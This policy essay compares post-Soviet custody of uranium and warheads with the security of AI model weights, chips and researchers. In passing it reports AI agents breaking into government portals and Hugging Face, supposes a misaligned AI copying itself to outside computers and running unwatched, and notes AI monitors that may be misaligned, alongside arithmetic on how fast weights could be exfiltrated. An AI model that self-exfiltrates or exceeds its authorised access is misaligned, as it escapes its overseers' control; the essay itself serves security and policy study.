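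How long a guarded item stays dangerous depends on what else is needed to maintain and use it. Highly enriched uranium needs no upkeep, so a thief could still sell it decades later. Warheads need maintenance, and those in Ukraine also needed codes that Moscow kept. Scientists' skills fade after they leave their teams. AI model weights fall somewhere between uranium and warheads, because the files do not decay but are useless without chips and electricity. Unlike uranium, a model also becomes less important as developers build better ones.

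The Soviet record gives the least support to the claim that new holders escape oversight. The largest transfer of possession gave Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus some 3,000 warheads, and all three joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspectors. They ended up under more international oversight than the Soviet Union had ever accepted. Thieves in the early 1990s did escape oversight for a while, but police are known to have recovered at most about 10 kg of uranium-235 from them. The Heritage Foundation also feared that a huge number of unemployed technocrats might try to overthrow Russian democracy, but this did not happen.

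The claim about correcting AI has no direct Soviet counterpart, because uranium cannot be misaligned. The nearest comparison is the number of people able to find faults in nuclear security, which the collapse increased. Foreign experts entered buildings that none had seen before, newspapers could report thefts, and Russian officials criticised their own accounts. A breakdown might likewise open a secretive AI laboratory to journalists and outside researchers. But they could examine only the models that were still there, and the staff who knew how to test those models might have left. This last step therefore depends mostly on whether the people who understand a model stay with it.

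Each extra step weakens the argument. Suppose that, after a breakdown begins, each of the last four steps has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have. The chance that all four happen is then about 41%. For Soviet warheads, the sequence stopped early because the custodians stayed. For uranium, it continued until thieves had the material, but only in small amounts as far as anyone knows. Even a much lower probability could justify preparations for AI, because the possible harm is so large.

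### What the published comparisons cover

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed using methods from nuclear non-proliferation to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Their proposal draws the closest parallel between nuclear and AI controls. Governments would treat advanced chips like fissile material. They would know where the chips are, monitor shipments, keep inventories and stop smuggling, perhaps with chips that can report their location. They would treat the weights of the most advanced models like weapon secrets and restrict who can see them.

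Their proposal needs working states to inspect shipments, update the inventory and prosecute smugglers, so it offers little guidance for a country whose customs service has stopped working. If governments adopted it before a breakdown, it could make the breakdown less dangerous, because they would know what could go missing, which Soviet officials often did not.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by 19 researchers at OpenAI, universities and think tanks, makes the most detailed case for controlling compute. The paper, which includes an appendix on the analogy between compute and uranium, gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large, power-hungry data centre that is hard to hide. An owner can physically keep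 other people away from a chip. Officials can measure and verify computing power. And a small number of companies dominate key stages of chip production. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these advantages, because people can easily share them and many can use them at once.

Sastry and colleagues also list the limits of such controls. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute. Controls give people a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply, and they could threaten privacy or put too much power in a few hands.

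The analogy with uranium fails most clearly because algorithms improve. Physics sets the amount of material a bomb needs, so the IAEA's significant quantity means the same today as it did in 1991. But if better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a developer would need only about 3% as much after five years. A stock of chips that was too small to worry about when a state began to break down could then become dangerous without anyone adding to it.

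Two measures that Sastry and colleagues discuss have close Soviet counterparts. One would require several parties to approve a risky training run, much like the two-person rule at nuclear plants. The other would let someone disable or restrict chips remotely, as Moscow could withhold the codes for the missiles in Ukraine.

Remote locking is probably the most useful Soviet lesson for AI, because a remote lock can protect something even after its owner has lost physical possession of it. It worked in Ukraine because the General Staff in Moscow survived and kept the codes. A lock on AI chips would likewise need a key holder outside the country that was breaking down, and few governments would let a foreign power hold the key to their data centres. Such chip locks are also only a proposal. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of their ideas would be desirable, and say some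 still need basic research.

Most other comparisons concern relations between strong states. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish research institute FIIA, warns that leaders who treat AI as an arms race may push one another into unsafe practices, and recommends reciprocal steps to reduce the risk. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* discusses whether the first country to build a superhuman AI could disable its enemies' command systems. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) ask where the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons holds and where it fails.

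CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* comes closer to discussing state breakdown. It calls the comparison between AI and nuclear war misleadingly simple and prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through connected systems in complex and uncertain ways. State breakdown spreads similarly, as when unpaid wages lead to empty guard posts. But the article is about AI disrupting society, whereas the Soviet argument is that a society already in disorder could lose control of its AI. Both could happen at once, and each would then make the other worse.

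### Private companies as custodians

The Soviet state owned everything it guarded, whereas private companies in several countries own most of the advanced AI models and the data centres that run them. A breakdown of the state in one of those countries would affect AI indirectly, through the public services the companies depend on.

If the courts stopped working, a company could no longer prevent an employee from taking its secrets to a competitor. Without reliable police, it would have to protect its buildings with its own guards. If the banks failed, it might be unable to pay those guards or its engineers, as happened to Russian laboratories in 1993. If nobody enforced export rules, its chips could go to any buyer. People evade those rules even in a working state. Nvidia's chief executive told Congress in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's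 chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

In Russia in 1998, power cuts switched off alarms protecting uranium but left the uranium as dangerous as before. A power cut at a data centre would switch off the AI as well as the alarms, so a long blackout would offer some protection, unless someone moved the chips or a copy of the weights to a place that still had power.

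Private ownership could make custody more robust in some ways. A company with customers abroad can pay its staff when its government can't. It can also move its work to a safer country, which the managers of Mayak could not have done with their plutonium. But a company can go bankrupt even when the state is healthy, and its creditors would then want to sell what it owned.

The best precedent for private companies holding something this dangerous is the American nuclear industry of the 1950s and 1960s, when companies with bomb material decided for themselves how to protect it. Bunn describes an official photograph of containers holding 48 kg of highly enriched uranium on an unguarded trolley at an airport. At another site, the main barrier around the uranium was a wall that a thief could have cut with tin snips. The first rules came only in 1970 and were weak. Stricter ones followed in 1973,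 after terrorists attacked the Munich Olympics. Companies objected at every stage, even to the government's first request for a couple of armed guards on shipments of bomb material.

The companies may have been acting in their own financial interest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theft of an AI model would cost its owner $1 billion and everyone else $100 billion. A security system costs $50 million and lowers the chance of theft by two percentage points. The system is worth 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million, to the company, so the company does not buy it. It is worth about $2 billion to society. Only a government can make the company take the larger figure into account, by regulating it or paying for the system, and a government that is breaking down can do neither. This is perhaps the strongest form of the worry about private AI companies, because it requires only that rules lapse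 and companies go back to protecting what matters to them, not that anyone storm a data centre.

### Uranium stays where it is

Unguarded uranium or plutonium, like the plutonium in the abandoned shafts at Semipalatinsk, stays where it is until someone takes it. AI agents can act, carrying out tasks online with little supervision. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government pages, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests.

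A shortage of buyers was one of the main limits on nuclear theft. Smirnov had a motive and access but no customer. A misaligned AI system could be both the thing that needs guarding and the insider who helps it leave, and it would not need a customer. If it copied itself to an outside computer and nobody was watching, it could continue whatever it was doing for as long as it had electricity and a network connection.

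AI systems' ability to act could also help protect them from theft. Unlike the unpaid Russian guards of 1998, monitoring software does not need food, so companies could use AI systems to watch data centres even when they could no longer pay people to do it. But this protection would be weakest when it was most needed, because the system doing the watching might be misaligned and fewer people would be there to check its reports.

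Disposing of an AI model would also be different from disposing of nuclear material. Russia took 18 years to dilute 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium and ship it to the United States. A company could delete a model in minutes, but no inspector could be sure that it had deleted every copy.

### What outside help needed

The American programmes in Russia depended on four conditions. The owner had to consent, and someone had to pay. People on the two sides had to trust each other enough to work together. The Americans also needed a way to check the work without learning secrets that Russia wanted to protect.

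Russia met the first two conditions for about 20 years because of its unusual position. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up their warheads, so the Americans had one government to deal with over most of the arsenal. That government was poor and wanted good relations with the West. The Stimson Center, an American research organisation, writes that the programmes were possible only "when Moscow was a supplicant" and Washington was generous to its old rival. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) says the aid was crucial when the former Soviet states had very little money for such work. Russia withdrew its consent soon after it stopped needing the money.

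Because they had consent, the Americans also learned things that spies might not have. The Nunn–Lugar programme gave a former US assistant secretary of defence a reason to fly to sites and talk to the scientists there, a kind of intelligence gathering he calls "GOINT" or "ASKINT" in Statecraft's *How to Secure Weapons Grade Uranium*.

None of the four conditions yet exists for AI in the form it took in Russia. The closest thing is a new dialogue between the United States and China. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides first discussed AI that September, during trade talks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it.

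Later that month President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, the two sides scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November.

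On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement.

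#### Consent

China and the United States have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has announced that it will let the other's experts into its laboratories. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. In both countries, outside help would probably also need the cooperation of companies, which have their own secrets to protect.

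The warning channel depends on there being a government at each end. A foreign leader who called Moscow about a missing weapon during the coup of August 1991 would have reached the plotters. Such a channel is useful when two stable governments misunderstand each other, but much less so when one of them is falling apart, which is when custody is most likely to fail.

#### Money

The United States, China and their largest AI companies are rich, so none of them now needs a donor. If either country broke down, it would need one, but neither government has announced a fund for such a case. Improvised help was slow in the 1990s. The first armoured blankets took seven months to arrive, and the new fences for Building 116 took three years. Help at that speed might still arrive in time to secure chips or employ researchers, but it would probably be too late for model weights, which a thief could copy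 in far less time.

#### Trust

Relations between the US and China over AI are more hostile than those between the American and Russian weapons scientists, who had known one another since the 1980s. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In early December, Beijing accused Washington of creating a technological iron curtain.

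Contacts between scientists look somewhat more promising. At a forum in Hong Kong, Chinese experts rejected calls by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow AI development, but favoured working with the United States on safety risks. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish account of the forum, reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. These were public remarks by people close to the government, and making them is much easier than deciding to share data. Still, in Russia it was mostly scientists who persuaded the government to accept foreign help.

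#### Verification that protects secrets

The agreement on military AI has almost no verification. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. Compliance would be hard to check anyway, because an outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program approved it.

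Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to monitor what a data centre is doing without exposing private data. Such a method would serve the same purpose as the device that American and Russian experts built to check sealed containers for nuclear weapons. Although they built that device, Russia still did not open all of its most secret buildings.

#### An easier case

Outside help would probably be easiest if the breakdown happened in a smaller country that hosted data centres for foreign companies. Such a country might let the owners remove their chips for the same reasons that Kazakhstan gave up its uranium in Project Sapphire, and the owners could pay for the removal themselves. Even so, Project Sapphire took six weeks from President Clinton's order to the last flight, and it depended on secrecy.

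## Evidence on the custody of model weights

The Americans could spend six weeks removing the uranium from Kazakhstan because nobody could have carried off 600 kg of it overnight. Model weights are a computer file, and how fast someone could take them depends mainly on the data centre's outbound connection.

### What a thief would get

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for a study of how to protect weights. It concentrated on weights because they contain the results of everything a developer spends on training. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals weights does not have to train the model, just as someone who steals highly enriched uranium (HEU) does not have to enrich it.

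Someone with the weights would still need the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training begins, and enough chips to run the model. An engineer could leave with the architecture memorized, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. Running the model costs far less than training it. In 2024, RAND estimated the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

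Most people use a model such as Anthropic's Claude by sending questions to the company's computers, where the company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic did this in 2026 after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. A thief could run the model on his own chips without these checks and retrain it until it stopped refusing requests.

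Someone who stole a model's weights would get somewhat less than a paying customer does. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that an AI system may also include tools, an interface and ways of using more computing power to get better answers from the same weights. The stolen model would also stay as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief knew how to improve it.

### Five levels of security

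RAND defines five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers; guards at data centres; a log of sensitive actions |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
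| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No outside connection for weights that are not in production use; eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some said weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or impossible. The scale is therefore a record of expert judgement, and nobody has tested whether a system at level 4 stops the attackers it is meant to stop.

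RAND said in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security agencies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, add that AI developers lack governments' classified intelligence about threats. The strongest protection would therefore be unattainable if the state broke down.

A breakdown could also bring attackers that RAND's security levels mostly leave out. RAND's analysis of state attackers generally assumes a foreign government trying to steal weights in secret. RAND does warn that companies would find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets, and its list of threats includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. The Soviet Union had prepared for spies, and its collapse left it exposed to thieves. In a similar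 breakdown, an AI company that had prepared for foreign hackers might be just as exposed to a faction of its own country's army.

There is little public evidence about companies' security levels in 2026. In December the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the story, attributes this to two unnamed sources. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes a third person, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

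Anthropic had already admitted in an August risk report that its measures could not stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the level needed. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had many layers of protection and used AI in some of them. Anthropic's admission is somewhat credible because it was against the company's interest, although including its competitors made it less damaging. It also fits Rosen's judgement, since level 3 is supposed to stop insiders. Insiders also stole the uranium at Luch and Andreeva Guba.

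### The record so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None seems to have come to light in the year since.

However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. A Meta model appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. Bengio and colleagues presumably leave these cases out because they count theft separately from leaks.

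Several incidents in 2026 came close to weights without reaching them. *AI #192*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that friendly hackers got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff messaging system, through flaws in other companies' software. Other cases involved distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. That is about 670 per account, perhaps few enough for each to pass as an ordinary busy user. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation campaigns, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

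A company that distils a model gains some of its abilities without ever holding its weights, so guarding the weights does not prevent distillation. A foreign programme likewise gained knowledge from the Russian scientist who stayed at home and answered its questions by email.

The lack of confirmed thefts of model weights is weak evidence that none occurred if thefts rarely become public. The formula used for uranium thefts doesn't help here, because with no known thefts it gives zero whatever the chance of discovery. But if there had been five thefts, each with a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be about 3%. If each had only a 10% chance, it would be 59%.

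For thefts by states, the lower chance is probably nearer the truth. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public. Brundage notes that a hack might not hurt a company's reputation if the public never hears about it, so the company has little reason to announce it. Soviet thieves were often caught because they went looking for a buyer, but a state that steals a model for its own use doesn't need one. A criminal gang would have to sell the model or demand a ransom, and either could expose the theft. The record is therefore mild evidence that criminals have not stolen weights from the leading companies, and almost no evidence about whether states have.

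### How protection runs down

A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the owner limits all traffic leaving the storage system to 1 megabit a second, the same copy takes about 93 days.

Such a limit is possible because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. One megabit a second is enough for roughly 20,000 English words a second, which would satisfy a team of researchers but not a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. If the company raised the limit a thousandfold to serve them, copying the weights would take a little over two hours. This may be why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the idea. Some called it extremely useful and nearly free of cost to legitimate users, while others thought it ineffective and very costly. The first group may have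 been right about models used by a small team, and the second about models that serve the public.

The limit only slows a theft, so someone still has to notice it. If staff check the traffic every week, a thief can get at most about 8% of the model between checks. If nobody looks for three months, the thief can get nearly all of it. Smirnov's thefts went unnoticed for five months, which is long enough for a thief copying at 1 megabit a second to take the whole model.

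Someone also has to maintain the limit and the software around it. RAND reports that people found almost 30,000 critical faults in software of all kinds over a decade, about eight a day. Few of them would matter to any one data centre, but a company that stopped installing updates would gradually become vulnerable to publicly known attacks. If the engineers stopped coming to work, software defences would probably fail sooner than the concrete blocks over the plutonium trenches at Mayak, which would have slowed a thief even in a month when Russia did not pay the guards.

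### Weights compared with uranium and plutonium

A nuclear plant that measured its material well could discover that 30 kg was missing. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so no shortage appears, however good the records are. A company can log who opened the files and how much data left the building, but if the theft does not show up in the log, no later stock check will reveal it. RAND recommends that companies also keep track of their own copies, which is useful but will not reveal a copy held by a thief.

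A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, whereas a buyer of stolen Soviet uranium would have needed the material from about ten of the known kilogram-sized thefts to collect a significant quantity. The thief can then make a thousand more copies for almost nothing. The Czech police ended the danger from 2.7 kg of HEU by seizing it from a parked car, but if they had found a disk with a stolen model on it, they could not have known whether the thief had kept another copy.

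Weights are easier to guard than uranium in two ways. First, part of a model is probably worth little, while half a kilogram of HEU is still valuable. If a company replaced its model with a newly trained one every two months, a thief who needed 93 days to copy a model would never finish. Second, staff rarely need direct access to the weights. Workers at Luch had to handle uranium to do their jobs, but Brundage points out that even AI researchers can do almost all their work by sending requests to a model they cannot copy.

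A removal like Project Sapphire would achieve less with model weights. A government could fly a company's disks out of a failing country and erase any copies left behind, which would prevent later theft from that site, but it could not prove that nobody had already copied the weights. The Americans could not prove that no uranium had been stolen from Ulba either, because the plant's records were poor. But a thief there could have taken only what he could carry, and the Americans would still have removed the rest, whereas someone who had copied the weights could have the whole model.

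### How long weights stay worth stealing

Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, whereas an AI model can lose its lead within a year, partly because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues report that the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best of these open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. The gap may have narrowed since. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, says that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Most but not all of China's leading companies publish their best models, so the two figures do not measure quite the same gap.

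If free models trail the best model in the world by six and a half months, a thief who steals the best one has it for that long before anyone can download something as good. A government that fears a breakdown would therefore have to guard model weights for much less time than Russia has had to guard its nuclear materials. The companies in a collapsing country would probably stop training new models, and their old ones would fall behind while developers elsewhere continued. The known kilogram-sized thefts of Soviet uranium were spread over about three years. In that time, at the present pace, free models would overtake everything the companies held when the breakdown began.

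That pace may not last. If developers agreed to slow down, or governments banned the publication of dangerous models, a stolen model would keep its lead for longer. A stolen model also keeps its abilities, so one that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2036. Hacking is a partial exception, because software companies can fix the faults that a model has learned to exploit.

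One objection to guarding weights at all is that the lead is so short. If equally good models will be freely available within months, custody seems to achieve very little, and distillation could make the wait even shorter. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that one country is unlikely to contain open models because they are so easy to copy across borders, and that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards providers and informal channels that nobody oversees.

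Open models also have defensive uses. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban them, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. CBS News reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff used open models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models had wrongly flagged their work as an attack.

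The usual reply is that a few months can matter a lot for the most capable models. 80,000 Hours calls Claude Mythos, which Anthropic built in 2026, the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects China to have an equally good one within months. If a model is very good at finding software faults, those months give defenders time to repair them before everyone has a similar tool, and a theft on the first day would take that time away. Brundage adds that some weights will always need protection, because they cost billions of dollars to produce or hold sensitive data. He also doubts that distillation makes theft pointless. Even if the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's, which he has not seen proved, R1 was still weaker than OpenAI's best.

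Another part of the reply is that a stolen model would be free of safeguards at a time when no open model could match it. Gomes answers that safeguards can be removed from closed models too, citing researchers who did this to an OpenAI model for less than 20 cents through the company's own customisation service. This weakens the case for closed models, but a company could not shut down a stolen copy as it can a service that people abuse.

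The objection is right about most models. A government with a limited budget should not pay to guard a model when anyone can download one just as good, and Brundage agrees that many systems don't need such protection. Nuclear agencies similarly distinguish bomb-grade uranium from reactor fuel. But the few most advanced models are worth stealing because they are ahead of the models anyone can download, and a year of good custody would protect them for most of the time that lead lasts.

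### Which Nunn–Lugar measures transfer

Brundage is one of the few writers to bring the Soviet collapse into the debate about model weights. He describes it as a close call in which Russia and the United States worked together to lock up nuclear weapons, and takes it as proof that security can succeed. This is only partly right, since the last tactical warheads left Ukraine before any American equipment arrived. Uranium and plutonium are more like model weights than warheads are, because people did steal them, and the joint work to secure them came later and was never finished.

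The precedent of consolidating warheads applies well to model weights. Russia gathered its warheads from more than 600 storage sites into fewer than 100. RAND likewise tells companies to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely watched systems, and says that many other controls depend on this. Strong security at the main site does not protect the weights if a forgotten copy sits on a weaker system. Deleting spare copies is also easier than moving warheads by armoured train. But a company that serves customers from many data centres needs a copy in each, so it would lose some business by consolidating.

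Fast basic upgrades transfer too. Bengio and colleagues say that some improvements could come fairly quickly with coordinated effort, while others, such as securing buildings and the supply of hardware, would probably take years. The Americans in Russia divided their work in much the same way, starting with bricked-up windows and better locks. For weights, the quick measures would include:

- cutting the number of people with access
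- requiring two people to approve any transfer, like the two-person rule at plutonium stores
- moving models that are not in use onto disks with no network connection

The disks would need guards but no software updates, so they would suffer less if the engineers left.

The Russian experience also shows how people can overstate quick results. The US Energy Department counted buildings as secure after only limited work, and an AI company could also claim a security level it had not reached. Brundage wants well-funded teams to check by repeatedly trying to break in. Donors in Russia tended to buy equipment first and deal with upkeep later. That order would be worse for weights, because their protection degrades faster, so the first money should probably go to wages for staff who monitor network traffic and install security updates.

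The United States paid Russia to dilute 500 tonnes of HEU, but a similar purchase of model weights would not remove the danger, because the seller could keep a copy. Sharing security designs might work better for weights than it did for uranium. Brundage suggests that governments and charities pay for secure systems that any developer could copy from public documents. A company could adopt a published design without admitting foreigners to its site, whereas the Americans needed Russia's consent to improve security at a Russian building.

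More ambitious protection would be built into the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) used the judgments of more than 20 experts to rank priorities for AI security. The experts put a national strategy to deter theft by other states first, and a tamper-proof device for storing and using weights eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security services to AI developers, and two also worked on the RAND study, so the paper is not an independent check on RAND. If a state were breaking down, the device should probably rank above deterrence. A government that is falling apart cannot credibly threaten anyone, but a sealed device might protect weights after their owner lost control of the building, as the codes in Moscow protected the missiles in Ukraine. Brundage wrote in 2025 that the nearest existing technology, chips that shield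 weights while a model runs, could not yet handle models of the size that companies sell.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) advises the American government to make sure that model weights are secure before developers build highly capable systems, because a theft could badly weaken its response to an emergency. Timing matters more for model weights than it did for Russian uranium. The new doors and detectors in Russia came years late but still protected whatever uranium was left, whereas security added after someone has copied a model protects only later models.

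## Evidence on the custody of AI chips and the movement of AI researchers

Advanced chips are the AI input most like highly enriched uranium. They are scarce physical objects, a few firms make them, and an owner can count them. Sastry and colleagues based their comparison with uranium on these features. A thief who has copied a model still needs chips to run it, and cannot copy the chips.

In some ways chips are easier to guard than uranium was. Each has a serial number, so a custodian can count them as Russia counted warheads, without the weighing errors that hid losses of powder. The newest systems are also heavy. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said its Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly 1.8 tonnes and would not fit in a backpack. He has also said for years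 that there is no evidence of chip smuggling to China. But the weight need not stop smugglers, because they can order servers with false papers and send them by ordinary freight.

### How chips differ from uranium

A detector at a door can pick up uranium or plutonium, but a chip that is switched off gives off nothing to detect. Running chips are easier to find because they draw power. If each one needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Outsiders will notice the power lines for a site that size, but a few hundred chips in a warehouse look like any other computer equipment.

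AI chips also have many legal owners. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders, a few large distributors and scattered small resellers. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

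An AI developer can also use chips remotely by renting them in another country, whereas a bomb-maker has to get hold of the uranium. An inspector could therefore find every chip in its proper place and still not know who was using it. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. American rules generally allowed such rentals until the government tightened them in November 2026.

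Chips also lose importance much faster than uranium, mainly because the world's stock of computing power is growing so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. If the total stock grows at that pace, a country that holds a tenth of it and buys nothing more will hold about 0.6% after three years. Failures would probably shrink its stock much more slowly. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced only about 0.45% of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, more than 95% would still work after ten years, although old or neglected chips presumably fail more often. Old chips that work can still do everything they did before, and better algorithms may let them do more, so a declining share does not make them harmless.

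### What smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these controls rely on someone being able to check who uses the chips after a sale and notice when they pass through a third country. The controls do not provide either ability.

In the largest criminal case, prosecutors allege that people connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Bangkok, and that most of them ended up in China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that the conspirators used a hair dryer to peel stickers off genuine equipment and put them on dummy servers to fool compliance officers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Super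 Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. A Minatom official once claimed that Soviet inspectors could similarly have missed a dummy warhead for months.

Other cases involve plainer fraud. The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the indictment of Greg Lui, who owns a small computer company. He allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million, and a packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official soon afterwards that all 27 had gone to China.

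Lui's case has not reached trial, but Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of chips, according to the US Department of Justice. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026.

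Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes the most detailed estimate of the total computing power of chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025. The figures below are in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly alleged cases, added up | about 282,000 | none given |
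| Model based on chips leaving legal channels | about 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Model based on sellers inside China | about 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both models combined | about 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The model of chips leaving legal channels, like the estimate of undiscovered uranium thefts, divides the detected amount by an assumed detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, with a plausible range from 10% to 80%. Dividing 282,000 by 0.25 gives about 1.1 million. Epoch AI's estimate is roughly half that, because it assumes that some allegations are false and that some diverted chips never reached China. The detection rate is partly a guess, based on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud.

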